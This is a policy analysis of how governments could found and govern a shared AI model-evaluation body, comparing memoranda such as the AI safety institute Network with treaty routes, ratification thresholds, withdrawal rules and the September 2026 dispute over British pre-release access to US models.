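Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership in October, in a joint text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished. They plan to send sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which share intelligence under long-standing security arrangements. This would avoid the problem with classified findings for those five countries, but others, such as Kenya, Japan and France, would need another arrangement.

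| Arrangement | Date | Concluded by | Most specific plan for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US | 1 April 2024 | Ministers | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model |
| Australia–Canada | Published 5 March 2026 | Senior officials of two ministries | Joint projects on testing tools and methods |
| Australia–UK | Published 25 May 2026 | The two governments | Joint research on measuring and testing risks |
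| Canada–South Korea | 8 July 2026 | The two institutes | Exploring joint work on testing tools |
| UK–Canada, renewed | October 2026 | The two governments | Exploring coordinated evaluations |

The language has not become firmer with time. Britain and the US intended to "explore" staff exchanges in April 2024, and Britain and Canada were still "exploring" them in October 2026. Bilateral memoranda also multiply quickly, since ten institutes would need 45 to link every pair.

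### How the Network grew without a treaty

The Network avoids this by using one set of joint statements for all its members. The Network began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed on 21 May 2024. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" but did not name its members, its tasks or a date.

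Six months later, on 21 November, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the Network in San Francisco. Kenya was a founding member although it had not been part of the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had endorsed the statement but were not founding members. The Network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes it as "a forum" for technical expertise. Its members "plan" to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and the testing "may include" joint exercises. They adopted no rules on voting, contributions or leaving. DataGuidance reported that the US became the first chair.

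In early December 2025, just over a year after the launch, the members met in San Diego and confirmed the Network's present name and a closer focus on the science of measurement and evaluation, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became Network Coordinator. The US had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. The members could make these changes to the Network themselves because no charter fixed its name or purpose and no parliament had to approve the changes.

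The Network took another seven months to complete its first best-practice guidance, which it presented in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for independent evaluators outside government. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out its contents. The guidance covers how to define what an evaluation should find out, choose suitable benchmarks, keep model settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and log and debug the tests. Individual members published their own papers alongside the guidance. The Canadian institute, for example, argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker.

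The Network thus took just under 26 months to get from a statement of intent to common written guidance, almost 20 of them after its launch. No evaluator has to follow the guidance. The members also left detailed guidance on AI agents for later, even though they had tested agents together a year earlier. A memorandum can be signed quickly, but its non-binding form does little to help the institutes agree on methods faster.

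### Who designed the joint tests and who ran them

Joint testing went faster. In the first exercise, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on three benchmarks. The results came out with the Network's launch in November 2024. In a knowledge test covering 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

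The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and ten languages. For the languages, Singapore tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and human annotators checked the scores. In six of the ten languages, the annotators disagreed with the AI scorer more than 5 percent of the time, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15 percent). In July 2025, a third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Automated scorers disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on which model did the scoring.

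These checks are a good reason to pool work. Singapore could run a test in Kiswahili alone, but it needed Kenyan annotators to verify the scores. Translation and annotation also suit a memorandum because each institute can pay for its own staff's time.

The institutes shared the work of running the models much less widely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports on all three exercises to record whether each of the ten member institutes had helped design the tests and whether it had run any models itself. This gave 29 records, one per institute per exercise, because the US did not take part in the third exercise.

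| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Exercises it led, wholly or in part | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States, Japan (each) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. In the other 22, institutes ran models 13 times, and Singapore and Britain account for six of those. Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it.

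Kenya's role grew, but this did not change. In the second exercise, its staff annotated Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. For the third, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Four institutes that did not lead that exercise contributed substantially to its design, and Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model. The automated scorers did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused those errors, but the people best placed to notice them had little control over the scoring.

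Canada's record looks much like Kenya's, so national wealth does not explain the pattern. The explanation may be harmless. Canada could have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, and the reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's. It is also sensible to give one institute the job of running all the tests, because results from a single platform are easier to compare.

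Still, this pattern is to be expected when each participant pays its own costs. Whoever already has the computers and engineers runs the tests, and the others contribute what they can. An institute in Kenya's position cannot repeat a test when a new model comes out unless the leader offers to run it again. The schedule also depends on the leaders. The researchers looked until October 2026 but found no published exercise later than July 2025.

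Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and get direct access to models and computing power on written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped build. Institutes could put all of this into a memorandum. Paying for the computing power is harder, because a clause like number 10 in the Australia–Canada text would not help a poorer institute cover the cost. Some member would have to fund the others under a separate contract, and the memorandum should name that member.

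### Who may sign, and whether parliament is told

In Britain any government department can negotiate a memorandum. The Foreign Office does not keep a central list of them, according to a minister's answer from May 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Treaties* (2026). Britain does not routinely publish memoranda, and it does not register them at the UN, according to Inner Temple Library's *FAQ Treaties* (2024).

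The UK Parliament has no formal role in making a memorandum. By contrast, the government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that the government need not notify Parliament of a memorandum, and that there is no set procedure for debating one. Ministers often announce memorandums anyway. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) records that the technology secretary told the Commons about the UK–US memorandum 15 days after she signed it.

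The American rules are stricter. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to send the State Department any text that might be a binding international agreement. The department's lawyers decide whether it is one, whatever its title. The regulation's examples of arrangements important enough to qualify include continuing scientific cooperation that involves exchanging information or pooling data. A memorandum on joint testing could therefore count as an international agreement if the institutes meant it to bind them.

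Non-binding texts were once exempt from these rules. The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress only its binding agreements, and presidents increasingly used non-binding ones. Lawfare describes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as probably the most prominent example. Congress amended the Act in 2022, and since September 2023 the State Department has also had to report "qualifying non-binding instruments". A text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. A technical text can qualify if it is important to relations with another country.

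The agency that signs such a text has 15 days to send it to the State Department, which reports to Congress every month. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that the department must also publish most of these texts, at least once every 120 days. The agency does not need a specific law authorising it to sign. For every non-binding text in the reports published through July 2026, the State Department relied only on the President's constitutional power over foreign affairs.

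Two exceptions matter for an evaluation body. The department will usually not send Congress a text that comes out of the regular work of the UN, the G20 or a similar grouping and becomes public within 30 days. This exception probably covers most of what the Network issues. The reporting duty also does not apply to texts concluded under the authority of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. The Act therefore covers the memoranda of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department, but it would not cover an intelligence agency's memoranda with foreign partners if that agency took over the testing of frontier models.

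### The democratic objection

Critics say governments use memoranda to make real commitments without asking the legislature. In a House of Lords debate in May 2022, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), one speaker complained that ministers could sign deals as memoranda and never disclose them to Parliament. In March 2026, another complained that the enhanced scrutiny of trade agreements does not cover memoranda (Westminster Brief, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*).

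Even after the 2022 amendment, Congress learns of some commitments months after the executive has finalised them, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. The defence exception is also very large. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements after three law professors sued for the records (Cato Institute, 2026).

Governments argue that legislatures need not approve a text that creates no legal duties. The US told the International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments let states cooperate "with minimal procedural or other requirements" where legal obligations are unnecessary. A British minister said in April 2026, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that ministers treat memoranda like any other statement of policy. She added that it "may be necessary" to tell Parliament about those that raise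 questions of public importance, but did not promise to do so. Legislatures also keep their most important powers, because a memorandum cannot change the law or authorise spending they have not approved.

This reply is convincing for the Australia–Canada memorandum, which costs nothing beyond what the ministries choose to spend and changes nobody's rights. It is weaker for a shared evaluation body that receives companies' secrets, costs millions each year and issues warnings that could keep a product off the market. Legislators would have good reason to want a say in such a body, even if its founding text only stated what the parties intend to do.

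Much of the problem is secrecy, which the founders can avoid without a treaty. They can publish the full text on the day they sign it, send it to each parliament and report every year on the tests and their cost. They should write these commitments into the memorandum, because the British government says it sometimes keeps such texts confidential when the other signatories want it to.

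## How to conclude a founding treaty, and how long it takes

A founding treaty gives legislators a say that a memorandum does not, but it delays the body's start. The delay varies widely. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) entered into force nine months after it opened for signature, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years. Much of the difference comes from the clause that sets how many states must ratify and which ones.

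### From a mandate to a signed text

Governments first agree on a mandate that sets out what to negotiate, who takes part and the deadline. For an evaluation body, the mandate should cover money and immunities as well as testing, because finance and justice ministries will otherwise raise them after the negotiators think they have finished.

Each delegation also needs authority from its own government. Under article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a president, prime minister or foreign minister can sign a treaty without producing any document. The director of an AI security institute would need *full powers*, a letter from the government authorising the director to negotiate or sign.

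Negotiators usually work from one draft prepared by a chair or a sponsoring government. The technical parts of an evaluation treaty need not take long to negotiate, since several institutes have already tested models together. It is harder to agree on where to base the body, how to allocate votes and how much each member pays, because one member's gain on these issues is another's loss.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not yet bind anyone. By default, the Vienna Convention requires every participating state to agree to the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. The test ban treaty was negotiated in a Geneva conference that decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by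 158 votes to 3. Governments founding an evaluation body would therefore do well to settle their voting rule before the first draft circulates.

Ministers then sign, and the treaty normally stays open for further signatures. Once a government has whatever approval it needs at home, it completes ratification by depositing a formal document with the *depositary*, the government or organisation that keeps the original text and notifies the other governments. A vote in parliament therefore does not bind the state until the government deposits this document. Some governments "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead of ratifying it, with the same legal effect.

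### What a signature obliges a state to do

A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification does not have to carry it out. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided this is not unduly delayed.

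Article 18 would require little of a signatory to an evaluation body's treaty. The signatory could pay nothing, send no staff and leave its developers free to ignore the body without breaching it. It would probably breach the article if it obtained the body's secret test questions and gave them to a developer to train a model on, since the tests would then be worthless. Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, and about whether a breach requires bad faith.

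A government can end its obligations as a signatory by sending a letter saying that it does not intend to become a party. The US sent the UN such a letter in May 2002 about the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in December 2000. By contrast, after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright assured other governments that the US would continue to meet its obligations as a signatory.

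### Where parliaments vote and where they only review

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Britain's Parliament 21 sitting days to review a treaty but does not require a vote. Each time the Commons objects, ministers must give their reasons for ratifying and wait another 21 sitting days. If only the Lords object, ministers must give their reasons but do not have to wait again. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government should not ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda until further safeguards were in place, and Britain ratified it that April.

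The 21 days include only those on which both Houses sit, so the period lasts at least five weeks. A treaty laid just before the summer recess will probably not clear it until October. Ministers can bypass the procedure in exceptional cases, but Parliament would still vote on the order that gives the evaluation body legal capacity in Britain.

In the US, the President may ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent. In December 2012, 61 senators voted for the UN convention on disability rights and 38 against, which left it five votes short. The Senate can also leave a treaty without a vote, as it has done with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea since 1994.

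A *congressional-executive agreement* avoids the two-thirds rule. Congress authorises or approves the agreement in an ordinary law, which needs a majority in each House, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. The US joined the International Labour Organization this way in 1934. Scholars have disagreed about how far Congress can use this route. Laurence Tribe argued in 1995 that the Constitution reserves some agreements for the Senate, while Bruce Ackerman and David Golove held that practice since the 1940s had made such agreements interchangeable with treaties. The precedents for joining international organisations look sufficient to support using this route for a body that tests AI and costs some tens of millions a year, and the House would have to vote on the funding anyway.

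Germany's parliament votes on treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation, because Article 59 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, requires a federal act for them. The Bundestag can accept or reject the treaty but not amend it, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, takes part as it does for other federal laws. The government can conclude administrative agreements without such an act, but a treaty that gave foreign evaluators immunity from German courts would hardly qualify as one.

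In Japan, the cabinet concludes treaties with the approval of the Diet. Since 1974, successive governments have submitted treaties to the Diet if they involve legislation, create financial obligations or are politically important enough to need ratification. A founding treaty with compulsory contributions would therefore probably go to a vote. The lower house's decision can prevail if the upper house disagrees or does not act within 30 days.

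Canada's cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty. Under a policy in place since 2008, the government first tables the treaty in the House of Commons for 21 sitting days. Members may debate it during that time but cannot stop it, and they vote only if Canada has to change a law to comply.

| Country and route | Parliament's role | Majority or waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Reviews the treaty; votes on the order for legal capacity | 21 sitting days, which the Commons can keep renewing |
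| US, treaty | Senate votes | Two thirds of senators present |
| US, congressional-executive agreement | Both Houses vote | Majority in each; often 60 senators to end debate |
| Germany | Bundestag votes; Bundesrat takes part | Majority of votes cast in the Bundestag |
| Japan | Both houses of the Diet vote | Majority; the lower house can prevail |
| Canada | Reviews | 21 sitting days, by government policy |

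A government that only has to let its parliament review a treaty can ratify within a few months if it wants to. Where parliament must vote to approve the treaty, the timetable depends on who controls parliament, and an election can restart the process. Governments can shorten the wait by drafting the necessary national laws during the negotiations rather than after signing.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

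A determined sponsor can get a founding treaty signed in just under a year, as China has shown with the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organization on 26 July 2025. Interfax (2026) reported that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, endorsed the plan in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026. In June, according to CGTN (2026), China announced at a government press conference that it was speeding up the preparations. Ministers and other representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

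Before the day of the signing ceremony, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Some governments finished their own procedures only just in time. Kazakhstan's AI ministry, for example, had opened its draft decision to sign for public comment until 15 July, the day before the ceremony, according to Kazinform (2026). The Kazakh document mentioned up to 50 participating states.

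RIA Novosti (2026) lists the 29 states that signed, which include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. None is in the G7, and only Kenya is also in the Network. Qianlong (2026), a Beijing news site, reported that eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November China counted 38 founding members.

Most of the 38 "founding members" had only signed the agreement, though. China was the first to approve it. The Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, did so on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Three days later the foreign ministry described the organisation as still in preparation, according to Yicai (2026).

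Russia followed without a parliamentary vote. Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that the prime minister had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the foreign ministry was to notify China. Russian law requires parliament to vote before the country joins an organisation that takes over state powers or makes decisions that bind Russia. The use of a decree therefore suggests that the Russian government does not think this organisation can do either.

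It is harder to say whether the organisation legally exists yet. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian news site, reports that the Russian decree took effect on 26 November 2026 and that the agreement enters into force the same day. However, the decree taking effect does not imply that the agreement is in force, because a state's acceptance starts a treaty only if it meets the treaty's own conditions. China, as depositary, would be the authority to ask.

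The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Members have described its main functions as bringing technical standards closer together, making systems work with one another and supporting open-source development, according to a list in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that Russia's government also published. The list does not include evaluation, but the organisation's aims include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions", which might leave room for testing later. For now, China wants to concentrate on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports.

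A shared evaluation body would probably take longer than this to set up. The governments that signed in Shanghai were joining a forum for cooperation that one country had offered to host. Judging by the forum's published functions, they did not have to agree on who may see an unreleased model or what happens when a test goes wrong. The method is still worth copying. One government proposed the body, offered to host it, acted as depositary and set a signing date that the others had to meet.

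### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has taken much longer. In 2019 a committee began to examine whether an AI convention was feasible, and another, formed in 2022, drafted and negotiated the text, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first ten signatories were the US, Britain, the EU, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Georgia, Andorra and San Marino, as Eunews (2024) reported.

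Canada and Japan signed the convention in February 2025, and Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the Dutch government's log of the convention, shows that only the EU had ratified it by 29 June 2026. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, more than 20 months after signing. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

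The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to the Council of Europe, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The US, Canada and Japan would not count towards the three either. The EU's countries have left signature to the EU, so the three will have to come from states such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four suitable signatories had ratified on 5 December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

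The threshold of five ratifications is low, so it alone does not explain the delay. Perhaps the signatories see little to gain by hurrying, since the convention sets duties for each party at home and does not create a laboratory that late ratifiers would be unable to use. The founders of an evaluation body could give governments a better reason to hurry, for instance by letting only those that have ratified choose the first director and the location of its headquarters.

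The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through its existing AI Act, while Ukraine, on signing, announced "other appropriate measures". Offering this choice is a useful idea for drafters because it makes ratification easier by letting a state rely on laws it already has. It would suit an evaluation treaty less well if members need developers everywhere to submit models on the same terms.

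### How many ratifications to require

A treaty without a clause on entry into force takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Most drafters therefore require consent from fewer states, and some also name particular states that must be among them.

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953. Negotiators took almost three years to produce its Statute, which opened for signature on 26 October 1956. To enter into force, the Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the US. This rule ensured that the agency would start with several of the main nuclear powers, without giving any one of them a veto. The US Senate consented in June 1957, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July, the day the US ratified. Members have found it much harder to amend the Statute than to bring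 it into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its second annex ratify it, so any one of them can block it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. About 180 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the US have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

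Waiting for every country on the list made sense for a nuclear test ban, because a government that gives up testing while its rival keeps the option may be worse off than before. That reasoning does not apply to a body that only tests models, since five countries with a shared laboratory are better informed than they would be without it, whatever other countries do. It would apply to a treaty under which members suspend sales of a dangerous model, because their companies would lose business to competitors in countries outside the treaty.

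| Treaty | From proposal or first talks to signature | After signature |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Almost 3 years | In force after 9 months |
| Test ban treaty | 2 years and 8 months | Not in force after 30 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | About 5 years | One ratification by late June 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Just under 1 year | China and Russia had approved within about 4 months |

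The convention for a smaller scientific body, the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope project, took 22 months from signature to entry into force. With a sponsor and a low threshold for entry into force, governments might reasonably allow one to three years to negotiate an evaluation treaty and nine months to two years to ratify it. These are rough figures from very different treaties, none of which gave an organisation access to companies' unreleased products.

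An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. Ten states sign a treaty on the same day. Nine ratify it after 6, 9, 12, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 40 months, and one never does. The body costs €40 million a year, which the members split equally.

| Ratifications required | Treaty enters into force | Each member's yearly share at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Month 18 | €8 million |
| 8 | Month 30 | €5 million |
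| 9 | Month 40 | €4.4 million |
| 10 | Never | None |

If the founders require five ratifications instead of eight, the earliest members pay more at first. Their share falls each time another state ratifies, and by month 30 it is €5 million, the same as with a threshold of eight. They pay extra for a year, but they have a working laboratory during that year. If they cannot afford the extra, they can open with a smaller budget. A threshold of eight makes sense mainly when the body cannot do useful work with fewer members, for example because it needs speakers of many languages or because five states cannot afford the computers.

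Extra conditions can undo the benefit of requiring few ratifications. Suppose the treaty requires five, including the host state's. If the host is the country that ratifies in month 26, the others wait eight months for it, and if it is the country that never ratifies, the treaty never enters into force. A three-month waiting period like the Council of Europe's would move entry into force from month 18 to month 21 or 22.

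A condition based on money works in much the same way. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the US, which had the largest share, declined to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. It entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. If an evaluation treaty required ratifications covering 60 percent of the budget, any member that paid more than 40 percent could block it in the same way.

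The hardest decision about entry into force is whether to require US ratification. Without the US, the body would depend on contracts and voluntary access for most frontier models. Yet given the US government's objections to international oversight, requiring its ratification could keep the treaty from entering into force, as a similar requirement has done to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It seems wiser to let the treaty take effect without the US, which could join later.

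### Starting work before entry into force

Under article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. In the best-known example, governments agreed in 1947 to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from January 1948, and it governed much of world trade in that form until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

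Provisional application creates binding obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaching the treaty. The treaty required provisional application only as far as a signatory's constitution, laws and regulations allowed, and Russia argued that its law did not allow it to submit to such arbitration before ratification. The tribunal held that this exception applied only if Russian law ruled out provisional application altogether. Russia and the shareholders litigated that reading in the Dutch courts for years afterwards.

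Provisional application can bind a state before its parliament has voted, so parliaments have reason to be wary of it, and some constitutions restrict it. The safest approach is to list the articles that apply provisionally and let each signatory opt out. In an evaluation treaty, the list could include the articles on the governing board, the choice of director and the preparation of tests. Immunities and compulsory contributions should wait until the treaty enters into force, because in most countries they need a law or a budget vote. Any duty to make developers submit their models should also wait.

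It is often simpler for the signatories to set up a *preparatory commission*, a temporary body that prepares for the permanent one. The IAEA's commission came into being on the day the Statute opened for signature, and it prepared the agency's first conference and initial programme. The commission for the test ban treaty was also supposed to be temporary, but it is still at work in Vienna. The signatories created it in November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, by a resolution that gave it the standing of an international organisation and the capacity to make contracts.

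That commission already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The signatories pay for the network, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. States have thus had most of the treaty's monitoring for decades without the treaty being in force, though on-site inspections must wait until it is.

The division would be similar for AI. In the invented example, a commission created on the day of signature could hire evaluators, rent computers and test models that developers volunteer before the fifth state ratifies in month 18. It would need a host country willing to give it legal capacity and a few governments willing to pay in advance. It could not compel a developer to hand over a model, and its staff would have only the protection that the host country's law allowed. Signatories that already receive the test results might also see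 less reason to ratify. The founders can reduce this risk by giving the commission a fixed term, say three years, that only a vote of the signatories can extend.

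## How each form survives a change of government

Many of the governments that set up an evaluation body will be out of office within five years. Their successors may want to leave it, stop paying for it or change what it tests. Both the British and the American institutes have worked under new governments since 2023. In September 2026 the British institute lost access to unreleased American models, even though the government in Washington had not changed.

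### Two institutes under new governments

The British and American governments each created an AI safety institute in November 2023 without an act of Parliament or Congress. Britain's was founded under the Conservatives. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The American institute changed more. It was set up because of an executive order by President Biden, and Congress did not pass the 2024 bills that would have written it into law. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation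 Centre'*. The new center kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for national security risks. It also began evaluating "adversary" AI systems and studying how the US compares with its competitors.

Cooperation with Britain continued under the new names. In September 2025, OpenAI described security work on its products with both institutes, and the two governments signed a broader technology memorandum that included a partnership between the institutes. In December, the US paused work on the memorandum because of disagreements over trade. A memorandum that covers several subjects can therefore stall over a dispute unrelated to testing.

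A founding treaty would not have stopped the Commerce Department from recasting its own institute, because such a treaty governs the shared body and not its members' national offices. It could still limit the damage by having the shared body employ its own evaluators. A government would then have to persuade the other members before changing what the body can test, whereas if the body borrowed all its evaluators from national institutes, a government could change this by giving its own institute new priorities.

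### The access episode of September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved partners. The British institute (AISI) had not received it beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access.

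On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

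The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the US had already reviewed that model or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

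It is also unclear whether the request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that it was. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations, a limit the company could have chosen itself.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that AISI would again be able to test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

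Forty days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, all four models were in use, and it was too late to test them before release. But the US had not broken any agreement that the two governments have made public. Their 2024 memorandum mentions only a test of a publicly accessible model, and AISI gets unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with the companies.

### Whether a treaty would have kept access open

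A treaty could have helped only if the US had joined it and it contained a promise about access. Suppose one article read: "No party shall prevent or discourage a developer from submitting a model to the body." Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, so the US could not then have quietly asked its companies to hold models back. If withdrawal required six months' notice, the US would also have remained bound for all forty days.

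The word "discourage" matters because the White House reportedly asked the companies rather than ordered them. Trade law has a precedent. In the 1980s, Japan's trade ministry monitored the export prices of computer chips and pressed manufacturers not to sell below cost, without forbidding it. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In 1988 a panel found that this pressure amounted to a restriction on exports, because the companies had good reason to comply and the scheme depended on the government. A panel could treat a request from the White House similarly. It would be harder to prove that a company withheld a model because of the request, since the company could say it had decided for itself.

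The US would also insist on an exception for national security, and much depends on its wording. In Nicaragua's case against the US, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that it could review measures "necessary" to protect security, since the treaty did not leave that judgement to each state. Many other treaties refer to what a state "considers necessary". In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit routes, a World Trade Organization panel decided in 2019 that even under this wording it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the state had acted in good faith. The US holds instead that only the state concerned can judge its security interests.

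Djibouti v. France (2008) comes closest to the AI episode, because it concerned a promise to share sensitive information. Djibouti asked France for an investigation file under a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters. France refused under a clause that let a state withhold assistance if it considered that providing it would harm its security or other essential interests. The International Court of Justice accepted the refusal, so Djibouti did not get the file, but the court found that France had broken a separate duty to give its reasons.

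Courts are also slow compared with the release of new models. In July 2018, Iran asked the International Court of Justice for an urgent order against US sanctions and received one eleven weeks later. The British institute regained its access in about half that time, after Narayan lobbied for it.

A treaty would therefore probably not have prevented the interruption, though it could have made it shorter and more orderly. A government can reasonably want to patch its own systems before foreigners study a model that can attack them. An evaluation treaty could let a member delay the study of a named model for thirty days if it gives the body's board written reasons, and require a new decision for each extension.

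### The law of leaving

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, article 56 presumes that a party may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Drafters can set a shorter or longer period by including a withdrawal clause.

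The constitution of the World Health Organization has no withdrawal clause. When the US joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the US paid its dues for the current year. The other members accepted this. The US gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later with about $260 million unpaid. The founders of an evaluation body should write a withdrawal clause, if only to avoid an argument about whether members may leave.

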